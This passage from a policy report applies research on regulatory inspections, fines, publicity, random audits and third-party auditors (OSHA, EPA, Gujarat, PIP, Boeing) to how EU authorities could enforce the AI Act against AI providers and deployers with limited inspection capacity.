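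In fiscal year 2011 the EPA carried out 19,000 inspections and companies paid only $168 million in fines, or less than $9,000 per inspection, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. The agency's enforcement actions also required companies to spend about $19 billion on controlling pollution, more than 100 times as much as they paid in fines.

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) explained the puzzle by assuming that the regulator divides companies into two groups according to their record. It inspects companies in the lenient group rarely and fines them lightly, and it inspects those in the strict group often and fines them heavily. A company caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. It can return only if an inspector finds it complying, and even then the regulator may keep it in the strict group longer.

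Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this question in a laboratory game in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In one version, compliance costs a player 200 experimental dollars a round. Players in the lenient group have a 20% chance of inspection and pay a fine of 50 for a violation. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300. After each round, there is a 90% chance that the game continues.

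A player in the strict group faces an expected fine of 150 for violating (50% of 300), which is less than the 200 that compliance costs, so Becker's formula predicts a violation. But compliance is cheaper in the long run because it gives the player a 45% chance each round of returning to the lenient group, where violating costs only 10 a round on average. The chance is 45% because inspectors come half the time and the regulator releases 90% of the players they find complying. A player who always violates in the strict group never leaves it and can expect to pay 1,500 in total, while one who complies there until release and violates afterward can expect to pay about 877.

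The scheme gives companies with a good record an incentive to cheat and companies with a bad record an incentive to comply. With these numbers, a company would comply only about 31% of the time. But if the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and charged 300 for every violation, the expected fine would be about 88, and a company with these costs would never comply.

In an experiment, people followed the incentives, but less closely than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 decisions each, under varying compliance costs and chances of release. In the version above, the theory predicts 0% compliance in the lenient group and 100% in the strict group, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time.

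They also cite some supporting field evidence. Eric Helland found in 1998 that US regulators inspected pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation there, roughly as Harrington's model requires. Heather Eckert's 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections reduced later violations, but only slightly.

Other economists doubt that Harrington's explanation is enough. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that it relies heavily on companies being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and showed that the result may not hold when the regulator is uncertain. Heyes and Rickman suggest instead that the agency tolerates some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. Some companies may also comply because their managers are honest or want a good reputation. In a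 later review, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack conclude that deterrence is important but can't fully explain how companies behave.

To apply the model, an AI authority would mainly need to make repeat inspections, because a company won't fear the strict group if the next visit is nine years away. A small inspectorate could return to known violators every year, but only if there are few of them. It would have to track companies rather than products, since a provider could otherwise escape its record by renaming the tool.

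AI authorities may also be able to check for past violations, which pollution inspectors usually can't do because they can't measure last year's smoke. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment in which James Alm and colleagues compared two ways of following up on a discovered violation. When the auditor checked the player's next few periods, players cheated until they were audited, then complied for exactly as long as the extra checks lasted. When the auditor checked past periods instead, players complied more, because they couldn't undo past violations. Software can keep records, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data for an investigation. If fines covered every month of a violation, a low chance of inspection would matter less, as long as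 the logs were complete.

### What an inspection changes at the company inspected

Economists distinguish between specific deterrence, the effect on a company that a regulator has inspected or punished, and general deterrence, the effect on companies that only expect or hear about inspections. Specific deterrence is easier to measure because researchers know which companies were inspected.

The best-known study is *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected companies, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost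 of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a US House committee, Levine (2012) explains that the team measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that companies keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often make a company keep better logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries that would previously have gone unrecorded. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

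The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate for two reasons. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had randomly chosen companies, so they had to find matching companies themselves, and inspectors had some freedom to skip a company on the list.

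The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, describes 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, observed between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, and for those the reduction was 4%. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each injury prevented.

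The larger study is the better guide because it used a real lottery and covered many more workplaces. It suggests that an inspection brings a modest improvement that is still well worth the cost. But effects this small can't make up for low coverage. Suppose an authority inspects 1% of companies a year at random, and each inspection reduces injuries by 9.4% for five years. At any time, about 5% of companies will have been inspected in the past five years, so injuries across the industry will be about 0.5% lower. If each inspection reduced injuries by 4% instead, the industry-wide reduction would be 0.2%.

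The effect of tax audits is much larger. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used randomly assigned IRS audits to measure what people paid afterwards. The later payments came to at least three times what the audit itself brought in. The 2023 working paper by Boning and colleagues puts the figure at 3.2 times, after discounting future payments, and the effect lasted for all 14 years observed. At that rate, an audit that finds $10,000 in unpaid tax would bring in about another $32,000 later.

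Partly for this reason, each extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, against about $5 for people in the bottom half. The estimate of the later effect is imprecise for the top 1%. Studies in Denmark and Britain found yearly effects of a similar size, though over shorter periods. None of these figures includes general deterrence, so they probably understate the full effect of audits.

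A taxpayer who has declared a source of income once can hardly stop declaring it the next year without attracting attention. An AI inspection might have an equally lasting effect if it led a company to set up a testing procedure and hire someone to run it. If the company only fixed a fault in one version of a tool, the next update could bring it back.

### Companies that only hear about it

A small inspectorate depends on general deterrence, and the most striking evidence for it comes from press releases by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In 2009 OSHA began to publicise large penalties, normally issuing a press release only if the penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cutoff as a natural experiment. A company with a $39,000 penalty probably differs little from one with a $41,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to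 publicise the second company's violations. If the later behaviour of neighbouring companies changes sharply at the cutoff, the publicity is therefore the likely cause.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, show effects up to 50 kilometres away, where workplaces improved about three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected them. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. Injuries also fell, so the improvements were not limited to paperwork.

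An authority can't simply replace inspections with press releases at that rate, because OSHA could issue a press release only after an inspector had visited a workplace and found violations serious enough for a large penalty. If the agency inspected less, it would have fewer cases to announce, and companies might conclude that they were unlikely to be penalised themselves.

The effect was larger in places with strong local newspapers, and workplaces in areas with weak unions didn't improve at all. Johnson concludes that employers feared their own workers' reaction, since a union could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

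Evidence on pollution supports the same conclusion. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the targeted plant and at others, and significantly reduces emissions. One of these studies, by Shimshack and Michael Ward in 2005, found that an additional fine on one US pulp or paper mill reduced the violation rate among mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator had become tougher. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

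Two-thirds is a large response to a fine that was probably small compared with a mill's costs. But the mills were unusually easy to supervise. They were large plants with permits, they regularly reported their own discharges, and each state had few enough of them that managers would hear quickly about a fine at another mill. The study measured the effect of one more fine in an industry where regulators already had a long record, and an AI authority will not have one for years.

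### How much carries over to AI

In most of this research, someone other than the inspector could see the harm or check the company's figures. Injured workers claimed compensation whether or not an inspector came, and employers and banks reported many taxpayers' income to the tax authority. An unfair ranking by a hiring tool leaves no comparable trace, and the provider often holds the only data that could prove the unfairness. A manager at such a firm can therefore reasonably expect a lower chance of being caught than a manager at a paper mill, even if inspectors visit both equally often.

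A provider can also lower its chance of being caught. Suppose a small company has a 10% chance of inspection and faces a €1.5 million fine. If it keeps honest test records, an inspection has a 50% chance of finding a violation, and the expected fine is €75,000. If it never runs the test and that chance falls to 10%, the expected fine is €15,000. Skipping the test therefore saves the company €60,000 in expected fines. Doubling the fine raises that saving to €120,000, so higher fines can make violations harder to find unless the authority can also punish missing records.

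Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, an AI company chooses how much evidence about its system to make available and how much to spend on reducing harm. More evidence helps satisfy customers but also makes punishment more likely, so the company provides exactly as much as customers require. In their worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. When customers can't easily switch suppliers and there are no independent checks, the company reduces that chance only to 37%, although eliminating the harm would be best for society. If customers can switch more easily, they monitor the system more closely and the chance falls to 27%. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the model against data from real AI companies.

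The AI Act's penalties are only partly suited to deterring false answers. The maximum fine for giving an authority false or incomplete information is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, well below the maximum for breaching a high-risk duty. Suppose a company with €50 million in turnover would certainly receive the maximum fine of €1.5 million for a breach if it answered honestly. If it lied and the authority found out, it might pay another €500,000, for a total of €2 million. Lying therefore costs less on average unless the authority detects more than 75% of lies. Actual fines would be lower, and a lie would probably increase the fine for the breach itself, but an authority that relies on written answers should still expect some of them to be false.

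The rules are also new, and uncertainty about what they require weakens deterrence in a way that better inspections won't fix. Becker's formula assumes that a company which complies runs no risk. But if it is unclear what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, a company that tries to comply may be fined anyway. Suppose violators have an 8% chance of a fine and companies that make an honest effort have a 3% chance. Compliance then reduces the risk by only five percentage points, less than the 6.7 needed to deter the small company in the table. Clear technical standards would therefore increase deterrence even without more inspections.

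No authority could yet have fined anyone under the high-risk requirements, so companies will have to guess how strict the authorities are, probably from the first few cases and what law firms write about them. The evidence from pulp mills suggests that an early fine could influence many companies at once. By the same reasoning, if a court overturns the first large fine, or an investigation ends after two years without a decision, other companies will lower their estimate of the risk.

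Of the deterrents in the evidence, publicity seems the most promising for the AI Office. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding promises for the AI systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. National authorities must report their fines to the Commission once a year, which does much less to alert a company's customers.

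Whether publicity works as well as it did for OSHA will depend on whether anyone can penalize the company for its bad reputation. Businesses that buy hiring software could do this by dropping the supplier, because they face legal risks if they keep using a tool that an authority has found to be discriminatory. A hospital or a bank may drop a supplier for the same reason. Other providers would see the lost contracts and have a reason to check their own products. It therefore matters more that the publicity reaches companies selling the same kind of tool than companies located nearby.

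Publicity will probably have less influence on deployers. A rejected applicant can't bargain with an employer as a union can, and usually doesn't know which software the employer uses. A press release about one employer might worry large companies with legal departments, but a firm of 30 people may never read it or realise that its own software falls under the same rule. Authorities could reach more of these small firms through the software's provider, which knows its customers.

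## Where should scarce inspections be aimed?

An authority that can inspect only 200 of the 2,000 AI systems in its remit has to choose which 200. It can draw them at random, follow up complaints, or pick the companies it thinks most likely to cause serious harm. It can also inspect past violators more often and penalize them more heavily, as in Harrington's model. Most inspectorates combine these methods, partly because companies can find a way around each of them.

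| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | How companies can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Faults that nobody suspected | Most of the worst violators, because most visits go to ordinary companies | Gamble on a low chance of a visit |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and can trace to a company | Harm that its victims cannot see | Hide the use of AI, settle quietly, or file complaints against rivals |
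| Estimated risk | Companies that resemble past violators | New kinds of violation, and violators that look safe on paper | Change whatever the authority measures, for instance by describing a product as low-risk |
| Escalation | Repeated violations | First violations | Contest the first finding, or start again as a new company |

### What random visits achieved in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when inspectors can't choose whom to visit. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 960 factories there. In the year before the study, the regulator visited each factory about 1.2 times on average, and around four in ten factories received fewer visits than the rules required (*Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*).

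The researchers chose half of the factories at random and gave the regulator the resources to visit them more often. Each of these factories got one visit at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL. That comes to an average of about three visits a year.

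The extra inspections achieved little. At the end of the experiment, about 60% of pollution readings at the comparison factories met the legal limit. That share was only two or three percentage points higher at the factories that received extra inspections, and the inspections hardly changed average pollution.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect mainly to poor targeting. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator could choose, it visited half of the factories less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers modelled these choices to simulate other policies, and in the simulations the visits inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

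The regulator's follow-up was also weak. Even when a factory's last reading was more than five times the legal limit, the regulator dropped the matter at the next step about 70% of the time, based on figures in the supplement. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which visits belonged to the experiment, so they could not have singled out the extra reports to ignore. Even a well-targeted inspection gives a factory little reason to change if the regulator does not act on the result.

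The researchers also tried a much cheaper measure, a letter reminding some factories of their emission limits, but it had no significant effect. The factories presumably knew their legal limits already, whereas some employers that use AI don't know theirs.

A new AI authority shouldn't count on a threefold advantage from choosing its own targets, at least at first, because it will know less about hiring tools than Gujarat's inspectors knew about factories. Those inspectors had been visiting factories for years, and the researchers still judged their information about pollution to be poor.

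### When repeat offenders get more visits

Escalation needs less prior knowledge, because the authority acts on violations it has already found. The EPA puts the most serious air polluters into a category called high priority violators, who face more inspections and larger fines. A working-paper version of Blundell and colleagues' study describes a Texas oil refinery that entered the category in 2011, after workers closed the wrong valve and caused a leak. In 2012 the refinery had another small release of a kind it had had before, and the regulator doubled the fine. The pressure continued until the company made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 the refinery returned to normal scrutiny.

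*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used seven years of data on almost all US plants in heavily polluting industries to estimate how burdensome companies find fines, inspections and high priority status. For an average plant, the status alone was as burdensome as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's reputation. The paper then simulated a system without escalation. If total fines stayed the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To hold the damage constant, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%.

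The most useful figure for a small inspectorate may be one from the working paper, whose other estimates differ slightly from the published ones. Without escalating fines, regulators would have to carry out 120% more inspections, and pollution would still get much worse. Escalation saves inspections because plants clean up to leave the strict category, and the regulator can then leave them alone. Raising the heaviest fines further would add little.

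These simulations describe plants that could all expect regular inspections, which most AI providers can't. AI authorities could partly get around this by escalating on evidence that takes less work than a full inspection to gather, such as a missed deadline, a false answer or an unregistered product. The AI Office may already be doing so. Some of its August requests for information concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of its voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

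### Why some inspections should stay random

If inspectors check only the systems they expect to be in violation, they never find out whether they were wrong about the rest. Suppose an authority's risk score flags 400 of 2,000 systems, and the authority uses all 200 of its inspections on those. It finds violations in 60, or 30%, and concludes that the score works. Next year it updates the score with these results, and the score flags the same kinds of system again, because nobody has inspected the other 1,600. A score built with machine learning has the same problem if it learns only from past inspections.

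Suppose the authority moves 40 of the inspections to systems drawn at random from the 1,600, and finds violations in six of them, or 15%. That suggests about 240 violations in the group scored as safe, twice as many as the 120 in the flagged group. With a sample of 40, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 470. Even the low end is close to the number in the flagged group, so the authority would have good reason to rebuild its score.

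The 40 random inspections found 6 violations, while 40 more inspections in the flagged group would have found about 12. The authority therefore found about six fewer violations, a tenth of its yearly total, but learned that it had been overlooking most of the problem. It should also allow for violations that inspectors miss. If an inspection finds 60% of the violations present, the true rates are 25% in the unflagged group and 50% in the flagged group.

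Random inspections are also the only simple way to tell whether compliance is improving. When a targeted programme finds fewer violations than last year, the cause may be better compliance or poorer targeting. The IRS, for example, audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that selects other returns for audit.

The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this. All of its extra visits were random, which is far more than measurement requires, but the researchers needed random visits to work out how well inspectors chose their targets. A small authority that completes 26 inspections a year and picks three of them at random learns almost nothing from those three. The 27 EU countries could pool their samples. If each inspected three hiring tools at random, the combined 81 inspections would give a usable estimate for that kind of product.

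### Who can tip off the AI Office

Complaints and reports cost an authority much less than searching for violations, and by August 2026 the AI Office had three channels for receiving them. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* takes complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that people who use the tool need no professional link to the company, so consumers, competitors and campaign groups can complain. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build systems on someone else's model and believe its provider is breaking the rules. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider.

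| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | AI systems the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | The model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Models, and systems the Office supervises | Yes |

Members of the public can complain about a chatbot, but only downstream companies have a form for reporting that the underlying model breaks the rules for models. A company must give its name, explain why it qualifies to complain and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the case. Few start-ups will want to sign a complaint against a supplier their product depends on. A panel of 60 independent scientists partly makes up for this, because it offers another route for alerting the Office to dangers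 in a model.

Whistleblowers can report things that no customer sees, such as a safety test that a company ran but left out of its documentation. They can answer the Office's follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and the authority should tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool works best for developers with many employees, because a two-person company that sells a CV screener has nobody to report it.

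Incident reports come from the companies themselves. Providers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty, but that duty can have little effect before December 2027.

A regulator that follows up incidents can discourage companies from reporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins and then received formal questions that went beyond the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A third developer with a similar incident might conclude that keeping quiet is safer. To prevent this, the Office would have to punish concealment much more heavily than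 the incident itself, and occasionally check the internal logs of companies that have reported nothing.

The EU's register of systems can also help an authority choose what to inspect, because it will include products whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have left these products out, but the European Parliament and Council kept them in. National authorities may ask providers for their written reasons. Suppose 300 hiring products claim the exemption and a lawyer needs two hours to read each provider's reasons. The reading would take 600 hours, as much as three full inspections, and would give the authority a list of the least convincing claims. Providers will learn which reasons pass, so the authority should still inspect a few products whose claims are convincing.

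### One model, 5,000 deployments

The most hopeful argument for a small inspectorate is that it may not need to visit most deployers. If thousands of systems run on the same model, inspecting that model checks a component they all share.

Suppose that 5,000 employers use hiring assistants built on one model. The authority has 1,000 hours, enough for one deep inspection of the model or 50 checks of 20 hours each at randomly chosen employers. Each kind of inspection has a 60% chance of finding a fault that it can detect. In one scenario, the model marks down applicants with career gaps, which affects all 5,000 employers. In the other, the model works well, but 500 of the employers reject everyone below a cut-off score without any human review.

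| Where the fault arises | Employers affected | Employers corrected by one model inspection, on average | Employers corrected by 50 employer checks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| In how employers use it | 500 | 0 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the fault is in the model, inspecting the model corrects 3,000p employers on average, while checking employers corrects 30p + 3(1 − p). Inspecting the model corrects more whenever p is above about 0.1%, so the authority should inspect it even if it thinks the fault is almost certainly somewhere else.

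That result depends heavily on the 60%. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and inspectors with 1,000 hours may never test how it treats career gaps. If their chance of finding this fault is 1%, inspecting the model corrects only 50p employers and is the better choice only if p exceeds about 13%. A corrected model also doesn't help employers that run an older version, or a copy on their own computers, until they update.

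The employer checks are also worth more than the table suggests, because a few of them can show inspectors what to test in the model. If inspectors find the same bias at 30 of the 50 employers, they will suspect the model, and a report to the AI Office could lead to a correction for everyone who uses the model.

Fifty checks, though, correct only 3 of the 500 faults in how employers use the tool. Even if the authority chose its targets three times as well, it would correct only 9. It could correct many more by going to the companies that sell the hiring assistants. EU product law allows an authority to demand details of a product's distribution network, and a provider that runs its software online can usually see which customers have switched on automatic rejection. One request to each provider might identify most of the 500. The authority could also press providers to switch the feature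 off by default.

### When the harm depends on the user

Critics of model inspection reply that harm in hiring, lending and medicine often depends on who uses a system, on whom and with what data. An employer may tune a fair hiring tool on records of its past hires, and so teach it the company's old preferences. Two banks can get different results from the same credit model if one lends mostly to seasonal workers, whose irregular income the model wrongly scores as a credit risk.

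Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against their own hospital's records and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the one with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, while the developer had reported 76% to 83%. Part of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis, but an inspector who had read only the developer's results would have expected the program to work much better at Michigan than it did.

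When amending the Act, the European Parliament and Council noted that deployers' actions can cause harmful bias. They allowed deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An employer can therefore test its own rankings for bias, and an inspector can ask an employer that hasn't done so to explain why.

Gardhouse and colleagues take the argument further for AI agents. They expect rules built around individual models or systems to fail against risks that arise once agents are deployed in real settings. For example, the shopkeeping agent did well in one office and lost money in another.

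The reply is right that a good model inspection can't certify what 5,000 deployers do. But that is not a strong reason to start with deployers, because the authority can reach so few of them. Whom to inspect first should depend on the danger. If a model can break into other companies' computers, the fault lies with the developer, and no deployer could fix it. For bias in hiring or credit, an authority will probably get more from inspecting the providers of the finished systems, who control the settings and know their customers, and checking enough deployers to see what happens in practice.

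### What centralised supervision changes

The AI Office's new powers make it easier to inspect high in the supply chain. When one company built both the hiring assistant and its model, a single team can now trace a fault from one to the other without asking another authority for access. When the Commission proposed the change, it also argued that national authorities would save the cost of overseeing those systems.

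National authorities, which still supervise most employers, see the effects of a fault first. When one of them asks the AI Office to act, it must state the facts, the provisions it believes the company has broken and its grounds for suspicion. An authority that never checks deployers will have little to put in such a request. The Office would then depend on complaints, whistleblowers and the companies' own reports. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement will also depend on whether member states give their authorities enough resources.

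When a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system that the Office supervises, the Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider based in Ireland reports an incident at an employer in Portugal, the Office must tell the Irish authority, but the amended law doesn't require it to tell the Portuguese one, which is responsible for checking the employer.

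Who inspects a tool depends on who built its model, so two nearly identical hiring tools may end up in very different inspection queues. A company that wanted a less active inspector could in principle switch to another developer's model, but having to rebuild the product makes this an expensive way to avoid an inspection.

The Office's new power to recover costs could distort its choice of targets. It may charge a company the full cost of supervision and enforcement related to a violation, including staff time, but it can't recover the cost of an inspection that finds nothing wrong. If 30% of targeted inspections and 15% of random ones lead to a finding, the Office could recover twice as much per inspection from the targeted ones. Its managers would then have a financial reason to cut random inspections, even though these show whether the targeting works. The Commission could avoid this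 by setting aside a fixed share of inspections for random selection before the year begins.

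## Can private auditors and outside information take over part of the work?

Even an authority that targets its inspections well will leave most AI systems unexamined each year. Private auditors could check many of those. Companies would pay them, so their number could grow with the market without a vote in parliament, and they could offer engineers salaries that civil service rules forbid. Regulators in other fields have relied on private auditors for similar reasons. In northern India, factories often hired their own auditors to show that they obeyed pollution law because the state pollution boards lacked the capacity to check, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

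Under this arrangement, a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that gives failing reports will lose clients to one that doesn't. Violations can go unreported even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company has committed a violation, and each auditor has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The company asks three auditors for a preliminary opinion and hires the one whose opinion is most favorable. All three find the violation only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the company gets a clean report the other 78% of the time.

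### Who chose the auditor in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to remove this conflict of interest. They worked with the Gujarat regulator whose random factory visits had achieved little. A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

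Many auditors evidently skipped required measurements, even though the rules looked strict. An audit firm could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fund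 paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where few real readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

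The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported much more truthfully under the new ones, so the regulator did not need to find more honest auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and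 capping these reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The reform did not address plants that filed no audit, about 30% of each group.

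Mongabay India reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the study. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules also allow auditors to be assigned at random, and argues that the country needs pooled payment as well.

An AI authority could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Rechecking would be harder, because two honest auditors may test the same hiring tool on different applications and reach different conclusions, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe a field without standard tools or metrics, in which developers often document their work poorly. To tell a false report from an honest disagreement, an authority would first have to prescribe the test and require auditors to keep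 the test applications and scores so that someone else could run it again.

### Breast implants: eight visits with notice

About 300,000 women received silicone breast implants made by PIP, a French company. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system (its procedures for making the product safely), and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined business records or had the implants inspected, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In 2010 a French authority found that PIP had been using industrial silicone.

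Invoices could have exposed the fraud at the breast implant maker PIP. French appeal judges ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP's gel purchases from its only authorised supplier did not match the number of implants it made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

This was a different failure from the one in Gujarat. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). The certifier's checks were easy to prepare for, and the law required little more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem.

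Fear of lawsuits might make certifiers more careful, but the cases take years. The 2021 ruling ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, at least €39 million in total, 11 years after the fraud came to light. French appeal courts reached conflicting decisions that year. France's highest court did not hold until 2024 that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

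The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies that approve a provider's quality system to carry out periodic audits, but it doesn't require unannounced visits.

### Boeing: the company decided what to flag

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the company's designs meet FAA rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor caused new flight control software, called MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

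Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had raised concerns within the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but had not passed them on to the agency. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer scrutiny. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines, and no rule required Boeing to share that result.

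One party's staff wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's independent inspector general reached similar conclusions about the delegation. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were not independent enough. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. A larger staff could have asked more questions, but it would still have depended on Boeing to point out which parts of the design were new and dangerous. EU authorities could face a similar problem, because AI providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk rules.

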